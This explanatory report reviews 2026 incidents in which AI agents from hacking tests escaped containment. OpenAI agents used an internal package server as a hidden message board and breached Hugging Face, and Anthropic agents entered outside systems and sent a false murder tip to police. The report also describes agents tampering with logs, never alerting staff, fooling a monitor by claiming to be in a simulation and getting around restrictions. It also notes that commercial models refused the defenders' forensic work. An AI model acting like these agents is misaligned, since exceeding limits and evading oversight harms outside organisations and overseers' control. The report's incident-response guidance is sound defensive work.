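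The team rebuilt so much because it could not always identify the code it found. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the systems, and some of it resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, says the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. This is a good rule for a company that can rebuild machines automatically from a clean image, but inspection may be faster for one that builds them by hand. Either company should copy the disk before it starts.

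Hugging Face then had to establish what the agents had changed. The agents had gained the ability to alter source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes, and its published software matched the expected digests, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The matching digests are stronger evidence than a log search that finds nothing. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the absence of a bulk transfer in the logs doesn't prove that no data left. For this reason, Dubach approves of the first public notice, on 16 July, in which Hugging Face said it was still assessing the effect on customers. By 27 July the company could say that the agents had opened five datasets related to the test.

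### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its accompanying replay gives a count of 17,613 recovered actions, in about 6,280 groups.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had operated from a machine that an unrelated customer rented from Modal, a cloud provider. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own records. Other companies should not assume they are allowed to retrieve logs from somebody else's machine. Their runbooks should name a lawyer to consult and tell responders to ask the provider to preserve the logs.

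Reading thousands of actions by hand was impractical, so the team used language models. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download. Running it on its own servers also kept the working credentials in the logs inside the company.

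The model helped build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It also helped decode data that the agents had encrypted, which was much easier because the agents had left encryption keys in their logs. A plain text search found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding, so replacing only those would have left the other three-quarters working. This is a strong reason to start rotating credentials broadly before the list of exposed secrets is complete.

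Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion, gives a figure of about a day for work that once took three or four. Neither is a controlled comparison, but both describe a useful time saving during an active incident.

The agents' records were also poor evidence in places, with thousands of lines of incoherent text and many repeated actions. Rob T. Lee of SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, warns responders to expect large amounts of invented material. A model that summarises such logs may repeat an agent's false claim of success as fact, so each entry in the timeline should link to the original log line.

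The forensic model needs the same restrictions as any other AI that reads an attacker's text. A downloaded model may also have hidden behaviour. Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not checked GLM-5.2 for this before relying on it.

### What OpenAI saw in May and June

The trouble at OpenAI began in May, when agents in training runs could not complete tasks because they had no way to reach the files they needed. One agent left a note on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, asking whether another agent had the file it needed. Others found the note and replied, and the server became an unplanned message board. On 26 May agents also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. OpenAI does not describe any wider response.

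On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an evaluation based on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking tasks, and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason, but scanning may have looked normal during a test of hacking ability. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before.

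The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led incident responders to an administrator account and several repositories that no employee had created. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and stopped giving new runs a shared credential. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The evaluations restarted on 7 July.

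OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. The internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had described it in June. A search of earlier alerts about the same server would probably have connected the outage to a pattern at least six weeks old.

The repair also appeared to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent got through by another route. The responders had fixed the server but then gave the same kind of agent the same kind of task with access to it. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing them,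 or limiting how long agents could work on them, would have addressed part of the cause without requiring anyone to find the next flaw in the server.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

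The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (05:03 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based), after the monitoring tool detected unusual requests connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come on weekends.

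During the first hours of 20 July, the responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked the evaluation from running, cut off outgoing network access and eventually removed the package server from the environment.

They also found that agents running a different unreleased model had used key material and code from the shared server to regain administrator access. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames this on the clean-up after the first takeover. But OpenAI dates the theft of the server's signing key to 13 July, a week after that clean-up, so the agents probably left the material behind during a second takeover, which OpenAI had not yet noticed. Either way, agents can use what earlier agents leave behind, so responders have to search every shared store before restarting any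 agents.

Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face during the clean-up. The agents had stored stolen data in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

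The stored files also led OpenAI to other affected parties. One was the Organization 1 user whose account the agents had entered with a publicly leaked credential. Another was the Modal customer whose machine they had used as a base. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. Whether the compromise is in the provider's platform or a customer's application affects whom responders need to call, since the provider may be able to preserve logs but the customer has to repair the application.

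OpenAI took longer to contain the model than the test. By 23 July it had shut down the known runs of the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. A company that develops models therefore needs a list of every saved copy and everywhere it runs, and a company that rents a model needs a list of the agents and scheduled jobs that use it.

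OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, where investigators can still examine them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI deleted the model, investigators could not run it.

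METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour for OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned communication and that some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found no case in which the tampering changed the logs its monitors use. A company can't count on agents to warn it, since a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff and none did (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026).

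### From a reason to stop to a reason to continue

OpenAI is extending its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and tool calls to training and evaluation runs. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

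The last rule is probably the most valuable change. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed conclusive evidence that the alert was false to let it continue, and their investigation had shown that the alert was real. OpenAI is also developing software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every run of a given type at once.

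OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company tested this in hindsight, on behaviour it already knew to look for, and a page would have helped only if the responder had then stopped the run.

OpenAI is adding a misalignment protocol to its plan for AI safety incidents. Misalignment is behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended. The protocol will define severity levels, name the teams that must take part, and state who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. OpenAI's staff had seen both by the end of May, so with a working version of this protocol they would have escalated the matter weeks before the outage. The US government published practices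 for this kind of incident in October 2026.

### Three entries for a runbook

Many companies have agents that share a server, and many could become the victim or the unwitting source of an intrusion, even though most will never run a hacking test on an unreleased model.

When a service that agents can write to fails, the on-call engineer should treat the failure as a possible security event until someone finds an ordinary cause.

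1. Pause every agent that uses the service, including those that seem to be behaving normally.
2. Copy the service's storage and logs before restoring it.
3. Look for accounts, files and settings that no employee created.
4. Search at least three months of alerts and staff reports about the same service.
5. Find out what the agents were trying to do, and change the task or their permissions as well as the service.
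6. Restart a few agents first, with someone watching their network traffic.

OpenAI's responders carried out the second and third steps well on 5 July. The fourth step would have led them to the alert of 27 June, and the fifth might have led them to the unsolvable tasks.

**A contact route between companies.** Each company needs a security contact who answers at night, and a backup route in case an intruder has reached its email or messaging system. The first message should let the recipient search its own records immediately:

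```text
Time window (UTC):
Our addresses and accounts that may appear in your logs:
Your credentials found in our systems (fingerprints only):
Please preserve:
Our 24-hour contact:
```

A fingerprint is a code computed from a credential, and it lets the two companies check for a match without sending the credential. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July concerned possible harm to OpenAI and lacked the second line. A company that runs agents should also ask whether it could have caused the harm. If Hugging Face had already found the package server's address in its records, asking this might have connected the two investigations three days earlier. It is worth asking routinely, since Anthropic also discovered in 2026 that its agents had acted on outside systems.

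Before an incident, the company should choose a model for forensic work that accepts attack material, check it for hidden behaviour and test it on real malicious code from an earlier case. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a provider can tighten its safeguards without warning. Lee argues that a provider's promise of special access is no substitute for a model the team has tried.

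SANS recommends that most organisations rent computing capacity under an agreement approved in advance, rather than buy hardware. Renting is cheaper, but it gives up a benefit Hugging Face valued, because the logs and any credentials in them leave the company. Before uploading the logs, a small team could replace the credentials or use a separate program to remove them. The team should also practise forensics without AI. On the SANS panel, Lee compared AI-assisted forensics to an electric bicycle and pointed out that an ordinary bicycle still works.

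### SANS's nine questions

SANS has turned the debrief into a set of questions for checking readiness. It sells training courses linked to the questions, so it has a commercial interest in the answers, but a company can use them without buying anything. A team can answer most of them by timing or demonstrating something.

| Question, in brief | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Would a slow attack that began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday page anyone within the hour? | Hugging Face's alerts paged nobody |
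| How quickly could the team build one reliable timeline from an exceptional amount of evidence? | About a day, with AI |
| What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | One shared account gave the agents control of several clusters |
| How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did the team last do it? | Hugging Face began a broad rotation during the response |
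| Could the team switch models at once if its provider refused the material? | It switched to a model it had not vetted |
| What limits the company's own agents, and does the limit work? | OpenAI's network restrictions failed |
| Could the company prove that nobody had altered its software? | Published software matched its digests |
| Does the plan cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test? | The source of the attack stayed unknown for a week after containment |
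| Has the team rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week? | Two groups of agents attacked OpenAI's systems separately on 19 July |

The third question is perhaps the best place to begin, because one analyst can try to answer it in an afternoon. If nobody knows what a service account can reach, the team will also struggle to decide what to isolate at night. The question about suppliers takes longer because it requires contacts and contract terms that the security team doesn't control.

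### Was this an ordinary security failure?

Horatau argues that AI is mostly a distraction in this story. In his view, OpenAI put agents trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment that was not built for hostile code, and gave them all access to one server with an internet connection. Engineers have known for decades to expect a sandbox, an isolated space for untrusted programs, to fail. On the SANS panel, Joshua Wright found no new technique in the attack, and Ciaran Martin called it a failure of testing and containment.

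The objection is largely right about prevention. Hugging Face itself described the weaknesses as familiar, including credentials that lasted too long and access that was too broad. OpenAI closed the agents' main route by removing the shared server, which didn't require understanding how models behave. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. This incident can't settle that claim, because neither company had the basics fully in place. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers from METR and Redwood also expect that better security controls won't be enough as agents improve, but that is a judgement about future agents.

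The objection explains the response less well. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI did most of what a conventional runbook requires after a server compromise. It isolated the machine, kept the evidence, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and told the vendor. Those steps would have shut out an ordinary intruder. But OpenAI restarted the evaluations the next day, and within about a day agents had found another way to the internet. Horatau could reply that a proper review would have led OpenAI to remove the shared server at once. It might have, but only if the responders had recognised that the agents would keep searching for a way out.

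Martin also said that the model did what it was told. That is hard to reconcile with Axios's report that the agents often recognised in their messages that hacking real companies was not part of the assignment. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the agents' instructions and surrounding software made a difference. When models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its commercial products, the rate at which they attacked infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. A responder who looks only for the flaw in the sandbox will miss that remedy, though even the lower rate can produce an incident when thousands of agents are running.

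Hugging Face's experience fits the objection better. Its team could cut network access, replace credentials and rebuild machines without knowing whether the intruder was a person or a program. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance considers the swarm of agents the only new element in the attack. For the defenders, this mainly meant more evidence to read in less time. They needed to carry out the usual response faster and have a model that would accept the logs. OpenAI also needed someone with the authority to stop its agents, and grounds for stopping them before the cause was clear.

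## Anthropic's review of its agents' actions on outside websites

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned of its agents' break-ins by searching old agent traces, whereas OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents after an alert fired. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four incidents from tests of hacking ability. Each agent was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, agents got into the systems of real organisations.

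In October the company published a second report, about milder behaviour, including a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. When a company finds harm this late, there may be nothing left to contain. It still has to work out what the agent did and tell the people affected, and it needs the agent's trace to do both.

### Searching 481 million traces

| Search | Traces covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
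| July | About 141,000 from hacking tests in which Anthropic believed the agent could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million, including many tests unrelated to hacking | The same four, and nothing else as severe |

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent do the July search. Staff found the missing set while collecting traces for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. All four incidents happened in runs that should have been offline, so a list of runs that staff believe had internet access is a poor place to start a search. Firewall records are better because they show which machines sent traffic out.

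For the third search, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million traces that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years, so a search of this size depends on a model.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. A company can better estimate what share its search catches by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among its real traces and counting how many the search finds.

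The reviewing model can also be misled. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository in one of the incidents, wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read agents' reasoning after the fact, the monitor accepted this reasoning, concluded that no real harm was occurring, and missed the incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw each tool result without the rest of the trace. This suggests that reviewers should judge the tool calls and results before they consider the agent's reasoning.

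### Severity for whom?

Anthropic rated the model's behavior in three of the incidents on a scale from green to red, using criteria such as whether the model ignored evidence that its surroundings were real. It calls these ratings subjective. Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange. Claude Opus 4.7 received one green and two yellows, although it had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

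These ratings are useful to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a model, but they would mislead an incident commander. The harm to the company that lost records is the same however well the agent reasoned about its surroundings. Responders need a separate scale for harm to outsiders, and the Opus 4.7 incident would rank high on it.

The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts the milder cases by what the agent did:

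- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. In most of them, an agent that couldn't complete a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The cases it describes in detail arose in tasks such as web search, scientific analysis and form filling, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). A company that never runs a hacking test could therefore find similar cases in its own traces.

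The October cases are consistent with the September result, which ruled out only further incidents as serious as the first four. But they show that what a search finds depends heavily on what it is designed to detect. A search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement that an agent typed into a public form.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On Saturday 18 July 2026, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The agent had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in the tip form for one of the murders, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the agent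 as claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area".

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The agent submits the tip | 0 |
| After 18 September | Anthropic discovers it | More than 62 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | The police alert the public, and Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the notification date. The discovery date is less certain because it rests on a TechCrunch report, cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If that is right, at least three-quarters of the delay passed before the company knew, and it then took at most 19 days to tell the police. Anthropic notified the police two days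 before the report, so it may have timed the notice to the publication, though it may also have needed the days before the notice to confirm the facts.

The police searched their tip records after the call and found the submission listed as spam. The website had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic described the cases in its report as having "minimal real-world impact", and The Business Times put that phrase at the top of its story, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

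The police nevertheless called the delay unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they pointed to the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" behind each unsolved case. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

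The complaint is fair even though the tip did no known damage. The tip was labeled as spam, which prevented harm, but Anthropic had no control over that. If the tip had reached a detective, a false sighting might have sat in the case file for 81 days, and the detective would have had no way to contact the supposed witness. Anthropic also could not have known that the impact was minimal until the police looked.

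### Who could have noticed sooner

The police had the tip from the first day, but it was an anonymous message marked as spam, and nothing in it would have led them to Anthropic. The company had several better chances to make the connection.

The earliest chance to prevent this was before the run, when whoever designed the test could have blocked form submissions. An agent that invents tasks for random web pages will eventually reach a form that matters to somebody. PyTorchKR reports that Anthropic believes some of the failures might not have happened if the tests had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. The Philadelphia tip looks like one of these failures. It may not meet the usual definition of a control incident, because if nobody had forbidden the agent to submit forms, it arguably breached no limit. A runbook should therefore also apply whenever an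 agent sends false information to an outsider, whatever its instructions allowed.

A monitor could have stopped the submission during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a classifier like this would probably have let the tip through, because it looks for agents that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that go online unexpectedly, and the Haiku agent had been given web pages to work on. A daily list of the websites where agents had submitted forms would have been cruder but more useful, since a police website should stand out to anyone who reads the list.

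Anthropic could also have found the tip in its September search, at least four weeks before it notified the police, if the search included the Haiku trace and someone had set it to look for forms.

Agents occasionally try to report problems themselves. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A tool that lets an agent stop and message the on-call engineer takes little work to build. It can't replace monitoring, because an agent that doesn't detect a problem with its task won't use it.

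### Switching off the live internet

In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic must first confirm its security and monitoring measures, which is a more practical condition. No test can guarantee control, so a company that copies this decision should use PyTorchKR's wording.

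The decision is easy to defend as containment because it covers even behaviour that nobody has thought to search for. Evidence from outside the company also supports it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the agent took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so fixing misconfigurations would not have prevented these actions. It has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in such tests.

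Without live tests, Anthropic will find it harder to learn how its agents treat real websites before customers use them there. Engineers can save copies of web pages for an agent to read, but a copy doesn't show what happens after the agent submits a form, and it soon goes out of date. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that a page is a copy. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet.

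Restoring access in stages would limit both problems. Tests that only need to read pages could regain access first, through a proxy. This is a separate program that passes on page requests and refuses everything else, and it should also check where a shortened link leads before following it. Tests that need to submit forms could use websites the company owns, and use outside websites only with their owners' consent.

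The team should measure how often the block fails before relying on it. Suppose agents carry out a million browsing tasks a month, and in one out of a thousand an agent tries to submit something it shouldn't. A block that misses 1% of those attempts lets ten through every month. About 300 planted attempts without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is below one a month would take about 3,000. Someone outside the team that runs the tests should approve the restart, because that team has the most to gain from restarting.

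### A scheduled search

Most companies have far fewer traces than Anthropic and could search them every month.

1. List every agent that sent traffic outside the company, using network records.
2. Extract the actions that could affect someone else: submitted forms, messages, uploads, logins, purchases and deletions.
3. Have a model sort these by possible harm to the recipient, with the agent's reasoning removed.
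4. Have a person read the highest group and a random sample of the rest.
5. If a case looks real, page the on-call engineer, who checks whether the same task is still running and stops it.
6. Preserve the trace, then search for the same action by other agents.

The team should also run the search after any public report of a new kind of misbehaviour, adding that behaviour to the second step. Every search should include planted cases, and the team should record how many of them it finds. Someone other than the agent owner should compile the list in the first step, because Anthropic found its missing traces only when it had to assemble them for an outsider.

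### How long to keep the traces

The January incident went undiscovered until August, six to eight months later. A company that deletes traces after 90 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then. In the Philadelphia case, such a company would have deleted the trace on 16 October, nine days after Anthropic notified the police and perhaps while they were still investigating.

The company should keep traces for longer than 90 days even if it searches them every month, because a search can miss a case that a better one finds later. The retention period has to cover the longest delay in finding a case that the company thinks likely, plus the time to investigate. Based on the January incident, a year is a sensible minimum for agents that can act outside the company. If a year of full traces is too expensive or holds too much personal data, the company can delete most of the text earlier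 and keep a short record of each outside action, with its time, destination, exact content and run number. The company could still identify a false tip from that record, though it might not be able to explain it. It should suspend deletion while any case is open.

### An address for outsiders

Website owners who see strange activity need somewhere to report it, and a report that goes to general customer support may wait for days. The company should publish an address for reports about its agents and have the agents include it in the user-agent string they send with each request. Whoever answers should be able to search the traces by time and destination and reach the on-call engineer.

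This would probably not have helped in Philadelphia, where nobody suspected an agent. It would be more useful to the owner of a server where an agent had run commands, since the owner's logs would contain both the commands and the address.

### When the impact seems small

Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves. It is reasonable for the company to tell each affected party privately and let it decide whether to go public, but the private notices should not wait for the public report.

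A company could set its own notice deadlines based on what the agent did, counted from when someone confirms the action. The law may require faster notice.

| Action | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|
| Broke into a system, changed or deleted data, or sent false information to the police, a hospital or a court | The same day, by phone |
| Submitted another form without permission, or got past a token, fee or access limit | Within three working days |
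| Opened public pages that the task did not require | None, but keep the record |

The table leaves out the company's own estimate of the damage, because only the recipient can check whether anyone acted on a message. Many small notices could annoy recipients, so the company can combine repeated cases of the second kind into one notice. Each notice should give the time, the page and the exact text the agent submitted, so the recipient can find and remove it.

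An early notice should also avoid committing to a cause. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the agents had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the agents had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what the agents believed. The organisations whose systems the agents had entered could have acted on a notice that listed only what the agents did and when.

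## US government practices for agents that act without instruction, and the duty to report

In October 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests, three US agencies published advice on responding to such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA (National Security Agency) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect military and intelligence networks. The agencies write "super intelligence (SI)" where most people write "AI".

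Hale (2026) says the practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, and NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. A company with one customer-service agent still needs the advice on access, monitoring, shutdown and restart, but it can ignore the advice on copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

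### When the agent is the source

The agencies define a control incident as a significant breach of an agent's explicit or implicit limits through "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The breach doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or some information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, or it can be a control incident with no hacked system, such as when an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

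A prompt injection counts as an instruction because an attacker directs the agent's action, so the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They say the same about a deliberate backdoor, where someone has altered the model to misbehave in chosen circumstances.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a client list to an attacker | No, the attacker instructed it | Yes |
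| An agent leaves a hacking test and enters a real company's server | Yes | Yes |
| A purchasing agent splits an invoice to get around its spending limit | Yes | Perhaps not, if it used only the access it had |
| An agent deletes a folder on an employee's orders, but the employee named the wrong one | No, the operator's employee instructed it | Probably not, if the employee was allowed to delete the folder |

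The third case is less clear than the distinction between source and target suggests. The federal definition of an incident, which the agencies quote, also includes violations of security policy. If the company's security policy contains the spending limit, the split invoice is arguably a cybersecurity incident too.

The word "implicit" makes some cases easier to classify. Nobody may have explicitly forbidden Anthropic's agent to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, but few operators would say that their agents were free to invent evidence. However, a company can decide afterwards what it had implied. The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions on the task's scope and restrictions, which would also help an investigator determine what the company had implied.

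NSA's announcement describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Responders should use the full definition, because under the looser one a team might ignore an agent that switched off its own monitoring during a test but did nothing else.

### Before anyone knows the cause

Suppose an insurer's agent sends a client list to an unknown address. The agent may have read an email containing hostile instructions, a thief may have used its token, or the agent may have sent the list without outside influence. Only the last is a control incident. To confirm one, investigators have to rule out an adversary, but the agent may have read thousands of documents that week, and a scan that finds no hostile text in them doesn't prove that no adversary was involved.

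Some events are hard to classify even after a full investigation. An attacker's hidden text might ask an agent for sales figures, and the agent might break into a colleague's account to get them, which the attacker never requested. Judged by the agencies' phrase "primary cause", this seems to be an attack, but removing the hostile text would not fix the agent's readiness to break into accounts. One agent can also act on a note from another, as OpenAI's agents did. Neither the operator nor an outside attacker wrote the note, so it makes sense to treat the two agents' actions as one control incident. The definition allows this because it covers "one or more" agents.

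The incident form should therefore have separate fields for the source and the target, and the source should start as "unknown". Responders can stop the agent, save its trace and revoke its credentials before they know the source. They then need to investigate both possibilities, with one person looking for hostile text and stolen credentials while another checks whether other agents with the same model or task have done the same thing. If the team decides too early that the cause was an attack, it may restart an agent that will break its limits again without any attacker.

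### NIST's two workstreams

NIST had proposed a similar division at a workshop on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, model theft or data poisoning, from incidents in which the misuse or malfunction of AI causes harm. NIST planned separate workstreams to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI and to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

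The second category differs from the October definition of a control incident. It includes misuse of AI, such as a criminal using a model to help with a bioweapon, and errors such as hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. It also requires harm, which a control incident doesn't have to cause. If NIST limits this workstream to national security and public safety, a small company whose agent deletes its database may get little help from it.

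AI can also have other roles in an incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) gives the examples of an attacker who uses AI to write more convincing phishing messages and a defender who uses it as a decoy. Neither is a control incident, because the AI does what its operator wants.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin announcing the workshop report, gives the number of participants as more than 400. NIST still lists the update to SP 800-61 as future work, along with evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. For now, companies have to combine the October practices with Revision 3 themselves.

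### Ten practices in five stages

The agencies assign each practice to one of five stages. The last column of the table lists what a company could add to its runbook based on these practices.

| Stage | Practice | Addition to a runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | The agent's permitted tools and destinations, and a tested way to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Severity criteria, drills and a contact address for outsiders |
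| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Triggers that compare the agent's actions with its task |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | A regular test of each monitor, and an alert if one goes silent |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | A copy of the instructions and limits in force at the time |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Who may stop what, and in which order |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Conditions for a restart |
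| Report | 8. Affected parties | A contact and a first message |
| Report | 9. Government | Deadlines, and who files each report |
| Report | 10. The public | Who approves a public account |

### A shutdown that reaches everything

Two parts of the first practice concern shutdown directly. The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce them automatically. They also recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or near-miss. An entry in such a policy could be as short as this:

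```text
Scenario: an agent uses a credential nobody issued to it
Automatic response: end the run and revoke the credential
Page: on-call engineer
May restart the run: incident commander
```

The automatic response matters because agents work quickly. If 200 agents each take ten actions a minute, they will take another 10,000 actions in the five minutes a team needs to stop them. The company can measure its delay in a drill, as the second practice recommends. The drill should run until the last agent's network traffic stops, because a dashboard may show a run as ended while its queued jobs continue.

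An agent may also leave something behind that survives the shutdown, such as a scheduled task, a new account or a copy of a model on another machine. The agencies want developers to identify and restrict the ways this can happen beforehand. The runbook should list them, because an on-call engineer who has just ended the main process needs to know where else to look. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, which both reduce the number of places where an agent can leave something for the next one.

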